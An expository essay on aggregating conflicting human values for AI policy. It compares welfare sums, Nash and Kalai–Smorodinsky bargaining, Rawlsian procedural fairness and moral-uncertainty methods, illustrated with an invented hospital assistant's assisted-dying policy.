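# Fair procedures as a route to neutrality when AI systems combine conflicting values

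## Why a welfare total takes sides, and what a fair procedure is meant to add

Value alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. When a system serves one person, those values are first of all that person's own. Widely used systems serve many people with different conceptions of the good, or views of what makes a life or an outcome worthwhile. Some of a system's behaviour, such as its tone, can vary from user to user. Other behaviour has to follow one policy for everyone, because an institution must answer for it or because it affects people other than the user. Whoever writes that policy needs a way to combine conflicting views.

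The most familiar way to combine conflicting values is the welfare sum, or utilitarian sum, which picks the option with the highest total of individual utilities. A utility is a number for how good an option is from one person's point of view. The rule looks even-handed because everyone's number goes into the total. The main alternative is procedural neutrality, which means seeking even-handedness in how a decision is made rather than in what is decided. Such procedures include bargaining, drawing lots, choosing rules without knowing one's own position under them, and writing principles from public input.

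Developers of language models already combine people's values, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, with higher scores for answers that labellers preferred more often. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers designed the method for one person's feedback but almost always pool comparisons from many labellers. With one score per answer, a moral disagreement between labellers looks the same as random error. Labellers also tend to judge answers against criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness rather than simply report what they would want for themselves,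 so whoever sets the criteria partly decides how values are combined.

### One hospital, three policies

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant for its patients in a country where assisted dying is legal, and needs one policy for when a patient raises the subject. Under policy A, the assistant redirects the patient to palliative care. Under policy B, it presents assisted dying as an ordinary option. Under policy C, it answers if asked, gives the case for each side and offers a referral. Of the hundred people who have a say, 45 (Camp 1) believe that deliberately ending a life is wrong and that the dying are owed care. The other 55 (Camp 2) believe that people should decide for themselves how their lives end. The case and the ratings are invented.

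| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp 1 (45 people) | 100 | 0 | 48 |
| Camp 2 (55 people) | 0 | 100 | 56 |
| Average welfare | 45 | 55 | 52.4 |
| Average, camp 1's ratings × 1.5 | 67.5 | 55 | 63.2 |

The average for C is 0.45 × 48 + 0.55 × 56 = 52.4, and the other averages are calculated the same way. With a fixed number of people, the option with the highest average also has the highest total. B wins on the original ratings. If every rating in camp 1 is multiplied by 1.5, so that its members rate A at 150 and C at 72, A wins instead.

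The multiplied ratings describe what camp 1 wants as accurately as the originals, because both imply the same choices. The ratings are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the standard kind in decision theory, which get their meaning from choices between gambles. If a member of camp 1 rates C at 48, she is indifferent between C for certain and a gamble with a 48% chance of A and a 52% chance of B. On the new scale she rates C at 72 out of 150, which is still 48%. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the general rule that if *u* is an adequate utility function for someone, then so is *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*.

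Even a modest multiplier can change which policy comes out ahead. If *k* is the factor on camp 1's ratings, the averages are 45*k* for A, 55 for B and 21.6*k* + 30.8 for C. B has the highest average when *k* is below about 1.12, C when *k* is between about 1.12 and 1.32, and A when *k* is above that. Each policy therefore maximises welfare for some value of *k* between 1 and 1.5, and no fact about what either camp prefers determines which value to use.

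### What it takes to compare two people's utilities

A welfare total requires an interpersonal comparison of utility, a judgement of how much a change matters to one person relative to how much another change matters to someone else. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Harsanyi (2008) distinguishes comparing levels (is she better off than he is?) from comparing differences (would she gain more than he would lose?). A welfare total doesn't require comparing levels, but it does require comparing differences, because utilities in different units cannot be meaningfully added. In the hospital, someone has to judge how much a member of camp 1 gains from A over B compared with how much a member of camp 2 gains from B over A.

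Each camp's answer depends on its own conception of the good, so setting *k* means ruling on a dispute between them. A member of camp 1 can say that policy B makes her hospital a party to killing, which matters far more than the inconvenience of a referral elsewhere. A member of camp 2 can say that his own death is at stake, and that other people's disapproval of it hardly compares.

The ratings in the table already contain a value judgment, since both camps' scales run from 0 to 100. Putting everyone's best option at the top and worst at the bottom treats the distance between the two as equally important for all. List, in *Social Choice Theory*, mentions this kind of anchoring as a way to give comparisons empirical content. He also notes that it has trouble with expensive tastes and with adaptive preferences (people who have learned to want little can come out as fully satisfied). The scale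 also depends on which options are included. Suppose there is a fourth policy, D, under which the assistant refuses to talk about dying at all. Camp 1 thinks D is exactly as bad as B, and camp 2 thinks D is as far below A as A is below B. When camp 2's ratings are refitted to the range from 0 to 100, they become D 0, A 50, C 78 and B 100, while camp 1's ratings of the original three stay the same and its rating of D is 0. The averages are now 72.5 for A, 64.5 for C, 55 for B and 0 for D. The winner has changed from B to A, although neither camp wants D or has changed its mind about the other three policies.

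Another proposal is to measure welfare in a natural unit. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing utility between people, which many modern economists reject, and draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If everyone's smallest noticeable gain counts the same, their utility scales become comparable. But this unit measures felt happiness, and camp 1's objection to B was never that B would make its members feel bad. A sum in Edgeworth's units would leave out most of that objection. Leaving it out reflects a defensible view of what matters, but that view is one of those in dispute.

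The same question of what to count arises before anyone chooses a unit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate preferences about one's own welfare from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral judgements about how others should live and die. A total that counts only preferences about one's own welfare leaves out a healthy member of camp 1 who will never use the assistant. If the total counts all-things-considered preferences instead, it no longer measures welfare in the ordinary sense.

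Kenneth Arrow, a founder of social choice theory (the study of collective decision procedures), held that comparing utility between people is meaningless. List explains that, by Arrow's impossibility theorem, no method of ranking three or more options without such comparisons can meet five modest-looking conditions together: it should work for any ratings people might have, yield a complete and consistent ranking, follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options by people's ratings of those two alone, and give no single person the power to dictate. Amartya Sen showed that this holds even when each person's own scale records strength of preference. Anyone who refuses to compare therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions.

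RLHF avoids the question differently, by discarding the sizes of people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a recent result that pooling labellers' comparisons amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. If the labellers mirrored the two camps and reported their own preferences, A would get 90 points, C 100 and B 110. Applying a multiplier to a camp's ratings wouldn't change this result, because it wouldn't change the rankings. But few other changes to the ratings would affect the result either. Even if both camps had rated C at 99, so that C would have given almost everyone almost everything they wanted, B would still have won.

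Harsanyi thought that the sceptics exaggerated. People judge every day which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket, and he argued that they do so using a rough theory of how someone's upbringing, experience and make-up shape what they get out of their circumstances. The theory is imperfect and the judgements are often wrong, especially across cultures, but that does not make them meaningless. This seems right about pain, hunger and most ordinary misfortunes. But he conceded that the difficulties may be insurmountable for enjoyments an observer cannot share, such as esoteric abstract art, though he took comfort in the thought that few public decisions depend on such cases. The hospital's decision seems to be one that does, since each camp cares about something whose importance the other denies.

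### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities in the first place is also Harsanyi's, from 1955, and AI researchers cite it as a reason to align systems with a sum of preferences. Greaves states the theorem for a fixed population and a finite set of outcomes, together with all the lotteries over those outcomes, a lottery being an assignment of probabilities. It makes three assumptions:

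1. The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. For each individual, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that individual obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall; if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking orders outcomes by a weighted sum,

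U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

in which Uᵢ is the utility function of person *i* and wᵢ is a positive weight that stays the same whatever the outcome. The overall value of a lottery is the expected value of this sum.

This conclusion is strong, and many people find its assumptions hard to deny, but it doesn't determine the size of the weights. If every member of both camps has a weight of 1, B has the higher total, but if the weight for members of camp 1 is raised to 1.5, A does. Both rankings satisfy all three assumptions. Requiring equal weights does not help by itself, because rescaling someone's utility function has the same effect as changing her weight. If her utility function is multiplied by 1.5 and her weight is divided by 1.5, every total stays the same. Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, in which an impartial judge imagines having an equal chance of being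 anyone, but equal weights still require a common unit for measuring different people's utility.

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection: von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities come from attitudes to gambles and need not measure well-being, so adding them up is not by itself utilitarianism. Greaves thinks this dispute is mostly about words. She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning that Harsanyi could have missed. She accepts, however, that his theorem establishes at most a weighted utilitarianism, and the hospital example depends only on that concession.

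The theorem's assumptions have critics. It requires everyone to hold the same beliefs about probabilities, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, but the two camps may well disagree about how reliably palliative care controls pain. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the first assumption. Under expected utility theory, a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either outcome. Diamond thought the toss could be better because it gives each side a chance. If he was right, the fairness of a decision procedure has a value that any sum over outcomes omits.

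### Senses of neutrality

Whether a fair procedure would be neutral where the welfare sum is not depends on which kind of neutrality one has in mind. Political philosophers have mostly discussed neutrality for the state, as an extension of religious tolerance, but two of their notions also apply to an AI policy. Neutrality of effect holds when a decision leaves no conception of the good better or worse off than its rivals. Neutrality of justification holds when the reasons for the decision do not presuppose that one conception of the good is better than another.

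A policy can easily have a neutral justification and still favour one side. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, imagines legislators who have no opinion on whether the majority's religion is true, but who establish it as the official church because they expect this to give the state more authority in many citizens' eyes. Their reason favours no creed, but the policy favours the majority's. Similarly, if a hospital adopted A because its lawyers expected fewer claims, its justification would be neutral, but camp 2 would still get the policy it likes least.

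Neutrality of effect looks like the more demanding ideal, but in the hospital case it has the same problem as the welfare sum, because judging whether two camps have done equally well requires comparing how well each has done. A gives the camps 100 and 0, B gives them 0 and 100, and C, at 48 and 56, seems close to even. Multiplying camp 1's ratings by 1.5 changes C's figures to 72 and 56, so that C now favours camp 1. Patten prefers a third notion, neutrality of treatment, under which a policy gives rival conceptions equal help or hindrance, however well they then do. C, with both sides' case set out, comes nearest to this, though camp 1 may regard the referral as help for one side only.

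Patten bases neutrality on a fair opportunity for self-determination, a value he does not claim is neutral. Critics have focused on such foundations. *Neutrality, Political*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that a principle based on commitments of this kind cannot be neutral about all values. A similar objection applies to the choice of a procedure.

Social choice theory uses "neutrality" in a much narrower, technical sense. List defines it for votes between two options. A rule satisfies neutrality if reversing every vote reverses the result, so that it treats the options alike. The corresponding condition for people is anonymity, which requires the result to stay the same when voters swap ballots. A rule that kept policy A unless two thirds voted for B would satisfy anonymity but violate neutrality, as a jury rule does when it presumes innocence. In 1952 Kenneth May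 proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets both conditions, works for every pattern of votes and responds positively when voters switch sides. In a majority vote between A and B, B wins by 55 to 45. The rule has treated the options and the people alike, but camp 1 gets nothing it wanted. Neutrality in this sense is a property of the counting rule, and it doesn't guarantee neutrality of effect or justification.

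### Fair because of how it came about

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shows most clearly what a procedure might add by separating three situations. In the first, there is an independent standard for the right result and a procedure sure to reach it. For example, if the aim is to divide a cake equally, the person who cuts it takes the last slice. In the second, there is a standard but no sure procedure. A criminal trial ought to convict all and only the guilty, but it can fail even when everyone follows the rules. In the third, pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and the outcome is fair because a fair procedure produced it. Rawls's example is gambling. If people freely enter a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is.

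Two features of the idea matter for AI systems. First, the parties do not have to agree on what a good outcome would look like, which the two camps cannot do. Second, the procedure has to actually take place. Almost any distribution of money could have resulted from fair bets, so that possibility alone does not make a distribution fair. Likewise, if a hospital announced policy B and pointed out that a fair draw might have selected it, that would give camp 1 no reason to accept the policy.

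Under the welfare sum, the best option is the one with the highest total, regardless of the procedure used to choose it. A procedure is only a means of finding that option, so for someone who accepts this standard, a vote or lottery that selects a different one has produced the wrong result.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel brought Rawls's approach to AI alignment in 2020, arguing that the central task is to find fair principles for AI rather than true ones. He thinks no current moral theory is likely to capture the whole truth about morality, because every major candidate either has implications in some known cases that most people reject or leaves too much undetermined. Even if one did turn out to be true, people who reason carefully and in good faith would still disagree about how to live, a condition Rawls called reasonable pluralism, and evidence and argument alone would probably not bring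 them to agree. Building the theory into a powerful technology would then impose it on those who reject it, which Gabriel fears could lead to domination. This second argument matters more because it does not depend on doubt about morality. A member of camp 1 may be certain that assisted dying is wrong and still accept that she needs terms for sharing a hospital with people who are just as certain of the opposite.

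Gabriel also warns that it may be easier to build AI systems that follow consequentialist theories than systems that respect rights, because reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward over time, and act utilitarianism has the same structure. If so, designers will tend to end up with a welfare total unless they set out to do something else.

He explores three routes to fair principles. The first is an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles for different reasons. His main candidate is human rights, for which scholars have found support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the rights with the widest backing mostly forbid things and leave a great deal open. Published codes of AI ethics have a related weakness. A survey of 84 found that they converged on transparency, justice, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy,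 but differed over what these principles required. Both camps in the hospital would sign a promise to respect human dignity, and each would think it supported its own policy.

The second route asks what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want safe AI and rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests that they might value opportunities for human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose from it. A strong version of this last view would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst off.

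The third is social choice, either by continuously aggregating people's ethical preferences, which is subject to Arrow's theorem and related results, or by discussing and voting on principles. Voting has an advantage over the veil because the people concerned actually endorse the result, and Gabriel suggests that systems operating nationally or internationally may need such endorsement. But people must first decide who votes, in what forum and by which rule, and he concedes that the paradoxes of social choice may return when they try to do so.

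## Bargaining between moral outlooks

People who disagree about what is right can often still make a deal. Neither camp in the hospital thinks policy C is best, but each might accept it rather than have no agreement. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies which deal parties in this position should reach. Its best-known solution doesn't require judging how much a gain to one camp matters compared with a gain to the other.

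A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set, which contains every combination of utilities the parties could reach by agreeing, and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. The two camps can agree on A, B or C, or on a lottery over them. Each camp values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its ratings. For example, a 48% chance of A and a 52% chance of B is worth 48 to camp 1 and 52 to camp 2, or (48, 52). C is worth (48, 56), so it is just as good as this lottery for camp 1 and slightly better for camp 2. Suppose for now that if the camps fail to agree, each gets something it considers as bad as the other camp's favourite policy, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

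### The Nash solution

John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed the standard solution in 1950 and derived it from a few general assumptions. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, state these as four axioms:

1. Scale invariance: rescaling any party's utilities, by multiplying them by a positive number or adding a constant, does not change the agreement.
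2. Pareto optimality: no feasible alternative is better for one party and at least as good for everyone else.
3. Symmetry: parties with the same utility function and the same disagreement utility end up with the same utility.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an outcome that the parties would not have agreed on anyway does not change the agreement.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It picks the feasible point with the highest Nash product, which for two parties is

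(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point.

The proof starts with the point that has the highest Nash product and rescales both parties' utilities so that this point becomes (1, 1) and the disagreement point becomes (0, 0). Every feasible point must now lie on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If some point lay above it, a lottery with a small chance of that point and (1, 1) otherwise would have a product greater than 1, which is the maximum. In a larger problem where every point on or below the line is feasible, the two parties' positions are identical, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1). Returning to the original problem only removes outcomes that the parties would not have agreed on, so by the fourth axiom the answer is still (1, 1).

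The camps have 45 and 55 members, and the bargain ought to reflect their sizes. If all hundred people bargain as individuals, the Nash product has one factor for each person. With *x* for camp 1's utility and *y* for camp 2's, the product is x⁴⁵ × y⁵⁵. The same point maximises x^0.45 × y^0.55, which is more convenient to use. This is a weighted Nash product, with head-counts as the weights.

| | Utilities (camp 1, camp 2) | Nash product | Nash product, camp 1's ratings × 1.5 |
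|---|---|---|---|
| A | (100, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 100) | 0 | 0 |
| 45% A, 55% B | (45, 55) | 50.3 | 60.3 |
| 90% C, 10% A | (53.2, 50.4) | 51.6 | 62.0 |
| 90% C, 10% B | (43.2, 60.4) | 51.9 | 62.3 |
| C | (48, 56) | 52.2 | 62.7 |

C has the highest product of all possible policies and lotteries, including those not in the table. Multiplying camp 1's ratings by 1.5 changed the winner of the welfare sum, but it doesn't change the winner here. As the last column shows, it multiplies every product by 1.5^0.45, or about 1.2, so the order stays the same. In general, multiplying camp 1's ratings by *k* multiplies every product by *k*^0.45. Adding a constant to a camp's ratings has no effect either, because it raises the utilities of agreement and disagreement equally, and the product depends only on the difference between them.

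This is bargaining's main claim to neutrality. The welfare sum required someone to choose a value for *k*, and so to judge whose concern was weightier, but the Nash solution requires no such judgment. However, it also leaves out these comparisons when they are easy to make. The solution would be the same if camp 1's members faced severe pain under B and camp 2's faced mild inconvenience under A, as long as both still ranked gambles as they do in the example. Someone who thinks, like Harsanyi, that people can often make these comparisons well will see this as a loss of relevant information. The axioms also don't show whether people find the product fairer than the sum, which researchers have tested with surveys.

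The Nash solution multiplies the camps' gains, so A and B both score zero because each leaves one camp with no gain. A lottery between them scores 50.3. The Nash solution can therefore rank a lottery above both of its possible outcomes, which expected utility theory forbids. This fits Diamond's view that a coin toss could be better than either result because it gives each side a chance.

With a hundred individual bargainers, the same feature gives a lone dissenter some influence. Suppose one member of camp 1 regards C as no better than B and rates both at 0. Choosing C outright would now give her nothing and make the whole product zero. The new solution is a lottery with a 12% chance of A, a 13% chance of B and a 75% chance of C. The others lose almost nothing in expected utility, since the rest of camp 1 still get 48 and camp 2 gets 55. But there is now a 25% chance that the hospital adopts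 a policy one camp considers the worst. Someone who doesn't care which policy wins causes a different problem. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, points out that the method gives almost no guidance once any party is indifferent between all outcomes. That party can never gain, so every product is zero. Leaving such parties out easily fixes this, but that rule has to be added to the theory.

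C's victory also depends on the sizes of the camps, since C wins outright only if camp 1 has between 44 and 48 members. With 50 members in each camp, the solution gives C a chance of about 96% and A about 4%, and A's chance rises as camp 1 grows further. The range is narrow because C is only slightly better than a lottery between A and B. A better compromise would win over a wider range. In an example from *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019), an option worth 70% of the maximum to both sides wins outright as long as each side has at least 30% of the weight.

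### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms and showed that they also lead to a unique solution for two parties. It gives each party the same share of the most it could have gained. In the hospital each camp could gain at most 100, so the solution is the best point at which the two utilities are equal. C gives camp 2 somewhat more than camp 1, so equalizing them takes a lottery of about 93% C and 7% A, worth about 51.9 to each camp.

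This solution is also unaffected by rescaling. Multiplying camp 1's ratings by 1.5 raises both what it gets and the most it could have got, so its share stays the same. But the solution doesn't take head-counts into account, so if camp 1 had 5 members rather than 45, the result would still be 93% C and 7% A. This partly explains the difference from the Nash solution, since a Nash product that counted each camp as one party would also give A a small chance, about 4%.

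The remaining difference comes from one axiom. In *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, Rachmilevitch considers solutions that ignore the scale of utilities, treat the parties symmetrically and never choose an outcome when another would be better for everyone. Among these, Nash's is the only one that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that satisfies monotonicity. Monotonicity means, roughly, that if new options become available but the best that one camp could hope for stays the same, the other camp should not end up worse off.

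The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose someone proposes another policy, E, which camp 1 rates at 80 and camp 2 at 50. Camp 1's best option is still A, at 100. Yet the Nash solution moves from C to a lottery of 90% E and 10% B, which is worth 72 to camp 1 and 55 to camp 2, so camp 1 gains 24 points and camp 2 loses one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises both camps from 51.9 to about 61.5.

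A member of camp 2 could reasonably complain about losing even one point because of a proposal that made it possible for both camps to gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies monotonicity, but it does so by making the outcome depend on the best result each side could hope for, even if the two sides were never likely to agree on that result. Removing an option from the agenda can therefore change the outcome, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Neither axiom is clearly more neutral than the other, and in the hospital example, choosing between them matters much less than choosing the disagreement point.

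### What happens without an agreement

Suppose the assistant will keep giving factual answers about assisted dying unless the camps agree on something else. Camp 1 rates this default at 0 and camp 2 rates it at 50. The Nash solution is now a lottery of about 51% C and 49% B, worth about 24.5 to camp 1 and 77.5 to camp 2. Camp 1 gets roughly half of what it got before, although the three policies and both camps' ratings of them are the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives camp 1 only slightly more, at about (27.0, 75.2).

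Camp 1 does worse because it has more to lose. C is 48 points better than the default for camp 1 but only 6 points better for camp 2, so camp 2 would lose little by holding out. Economists have also derived the Nash solution from models in which self-interested parties take turns making offers. It makes sense to predict that whoever can tolerate a breakdown gets better terms, but this makes less sense as a standard of fairness between moral outlooks. Camp 1 has no reason to think it deserves less just because camp 2 happens to find the current default tolerable.

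| If the camps fail to agree | Disagreement point | Nash solution | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets its worst outcome among A, B and C | (0, 0) | C | (48, 56) |
| One person, drawn by lot, decides | (45, 55) | 98% C, 2% B | (46.8, 57.1) |
| A default that suits camp 2 better | (0, 50) | 51% C, 49% B | (24.5, 77.5) |
| A default that suits camp 1 better | (50, 0) | 53% C, 47% A | (72.5, 29.6) |

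AI systems nearly always have a default. By the time a developer consults anyone, it has usually trained a model that already responds in some way when a patient mentions assisted dying, and the model will keep responding that way if the consultation fails. If that behaviour is the disagreement point, the developer has settled much of the outcome in advance, and perhaps all of it. If the default is B, every other option is worse for camp 2, so camp 2 has no reason to agree to a change and the solution is B. By the same reasoning, a default of A leads to A. Nash bargaining can therefore select any Pareto-optimal policy that the developer started with.

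The parties may also try to move the disagreement point. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to situations involving threats. For instance, a camp might threaten to boycott the hospital to make a breakdown worse for the other side. If developers combined values by this kind of bargaining, groups would have an incentive to make credible threats.

The alternative is to ignore the actual default and choose a disagreement point by rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates. One is the anti-utopia point, at which each party gets its worst available outcome, as in the table's top row. Another is the result of a random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and does what that person most prefers. A third is a fixed outcome, such as doing nothing. In the hospital example, the anti-utopia point and the random dictatorship lead to almost the same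 policy, which gives some support to C.

But the anti-utopia point depends on which options are included. Policy D, under which the assistant refuses to talk about dying at all, is worth 0 to camp 1 and −100 to camp 2 on the original scale. If D is included, the anti-utopia point falls to (0, −100), and the Nash solution becomes about 75% A and 25% C, worth (86.8, 14.2). An option that neither camp wants has again shifted the result far towards camp 1, as it did when D changed the winner of the welfare sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose considering only Pareto-optimal options when working out each party's worst outcome. This excludes D, since A is better for both camps, and returns the anti-utopia point to (0, 0).

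That repair works, but it shows that choosing a default involves a judgment about fairness. Using the real default carries over whatever unfairness went into it. Replacing it with a better one requires a view about what each side is entitled to before bargaining starts, and the two camps may disagree about that too.

### Moral theories as bargainers

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt developed their version for a different problem, moral uncertainty, in which one person is unsure which moral theory is correct. The theories are the bargainers, and each theory's weight is the person's credence in it, or how probable she thinks it is that the theory is true. Much of what they found carries over to disagreements between people, because different theories' scores have no obvious common unit, just as the two camps' ratings do not.

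The main rival to bargaining is maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). Choiceworthiness is a theory's measure of how good an option is, all things considered. MEC multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. This weighted sum has the same difficulty with units as the welfare sum. A common response is to normalise the scores by giving every theory the same range, or the same variance, across the options. In the hospital case, MEC selects B with either normalisation, whereas the Nash solution with disagreement point (0, 0) selects C.

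One of their examples concerns Jenny, who faces two choices at once. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people nearby. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. The donation matters more under the utilitarian theory, while the choice about killing matters more under common-sense morality. The two theories' scores are below, with the utilitarian theory's first.

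| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction-risk work | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats this as a single decision, with the anti-utopia point of (−10, −10) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is to let the two die and fund extinction-risk work. This follows each theory on the issue that is more important according to that theory. If she instead treats the choices separately, each has only two directly opposed options, and the solution is a lottery weighted by credence. She tosses a fair coin over the killing and another over the money. The expected score is then 0 for both theories instead of 9, so splitting the decision is worse according to both theories.

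Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds and regard it as a serious objection, since people can't decide everything at once and any narrower framing seems arbitrary. Institutions face the same problem. A hospital writes many policies for its assistant, and if one camp cares most about assisted dying while the other cares most about what the assistant tells relatives, bargaining over both issues together could leave both camps better off. The result then depends on who decides which questions to bargain over together.

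Their other main objection concerns lotteries. People who are unsure whether to give to a poverty charity or an animal charity often want to split the money, and MEC usually can't justify this unless the benefits of giving diminish. The Nash solution can, but if the benefits don't diminish, it ranks splitting equal to tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winner. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be equally happy with the coin. In the hospital case, the formula likewise rates a 45% chance of A and a 55% chance of B as highly as a moderate policy worth (45, 55) for certain.

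They found that the bargaining approach is somewhat more resistant than maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) to fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny credence determines the decision because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. But a theory with 1% credence can still determine the outcome completely if a breakdown in bargaining would be disastrous according to the theory with the other 99% and only slightly bad according to the 1% theory.

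In their 2019 draft they tentatively concluded that the bargaining approach was "inferior to at least one version" of MEC, the one with normalised scores, though they added that this was not clear-cut. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote the published 2024 paper as finding that bargaining is not obviously superior to MEC, but "neither is it clearly inferior". The later verdict seems better, partly because normalised MEC also faces the problem of small worlds, according to work by Lloyd that Kaczmarek and colleagues cite.

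### Bargaining from a fair share

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a form of bargaining in which the disagreement point has its own rationale. They think someone who has 60% credence in one moral theory and 40% in another should normally spend 60% of her money as the first recommends and 40% as the second does. They call this view Proportionality. They build on a proposal by Plant (2022) in *Wheeling and dealing* and model the theories as traders in a market. Each theory owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in it, and may spend its share as it likes or make a contract with the others. Without a contract, each theory spends its own share.

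In their first case, Jane wants to give away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Neither theory can offer the other anything it wants more than its own cause, so they make no contract and Jane splits the money. MEC would rarely recommend a split. If Jane has 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second, and each theory rates its own cause five times as good per dollar as the other's, MEC recommends giving everything to deworming.

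Trade matters in another case, where Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people harms them. She could fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or malaria nets. If each theory spent half the money on its favourite programme, the two programmes would cancel out and achieve nothing. With *f*, *c* and *m* for the shares of the money going to fertility, contraception and malaria, the theories' scores are

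CW₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m and CW₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m.

Splitting the money between fertility and contraception gives each theory 0. Spending it all on malaria nets gives each theory 3 and has the highest Nash product, 9. Multiplying the second theory's scores by ten would raise that product to 90, and malaria nets would still rank first.

When a choice can't be divided, as in the hospital case, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket instead of money. The ticket's chance of deciding the matter equals the credence in the theory, and the theories can make contracts before the draw. In one example, flooding threatens giraffes in one mineshaft and canaries in another. A theory that values all animals equally would block the canaries' shaft, and one that ranks giraffes higher would block the giraffes'. A fair draw between these options is worth 15 to the first theory and 7.5 to the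 second. Blocking neither shaft, so that some of both species survive, is worth 16 and 8, so the theories agree to do that. Applied to the hospital, the method starts from (45, 55) and reaches about 98% C and 2% B. Kaczmarek and colleagues also offer a version without randomness, which picks the option that the bargain makes most likely, in this case C.

The three authors disagree about leaving such matters to chance. If someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and no trade is possible, the lottery gives a 10% chance that the person will push him. One author finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The authors answer the problem of small worlds by saying that a decision should include every plan the person can settle on now. Jenny can easily settle on a plan covering both of her choices, so she should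 bargain over both together.

Proportional shares are a better starting point for bargaining than whatever the developer had already built, because they don't reward the side that the status quo favours. When the parties are people rather than theories, this starting point implies that each of the hundred is entitled to an equal share of control. Many would accept that, but a member of camp 1 might reply that nobody is entitled to any share of control over whether a hospital helps to end lives. Bargaining can't resolve her objection, because it assumes that people are entitled to their shares.

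### Nash voting in reinforcement learning

An early attempt to build something similar into an AI system shows how much depends on whether the parties can make agreements. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, first released in 2020, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained agents on simple grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. One of their methods, Nash voting, is named after a different idea of Nash's, the Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Each moral theory gets the same budget of votes and casts them for or against the available actions. The system weights the votes by credence, takes the action with the highest total and deducts the votes from the budgets. Reinforcement learning trains each theory's voting strategy to maximize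 what that theory values.

In the basic problem, the agent can switch the trolley onto a track where it will hit one person instead of *X* people. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm the agent causes. The theory with more credence won, however large *X* was. Neither theory had a later decision to save votes for, so both spent their whole budgets every time. When Ecoffet and Lehman made the agent face two trolley problems in a row, with the stakes of the second unknown during the first, the theories began to save votes when little was at stake, and the outcome became somewhat sensitive to *X*. In the basic problem, the Nash bargaining solution would not depend on *X* either, because with only two options it gives a lottery weighted by credence.

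The double trolley problem adds a compromise. The agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch it towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit *X* people. The scores were:

| | Push the man | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is close to the best outcome for the utilitarian theory and far from the worst for the deontological one, but Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artefacts. The theory with more credence could always outvote the other, so its favourite outcome won instead of switching, the middle option.

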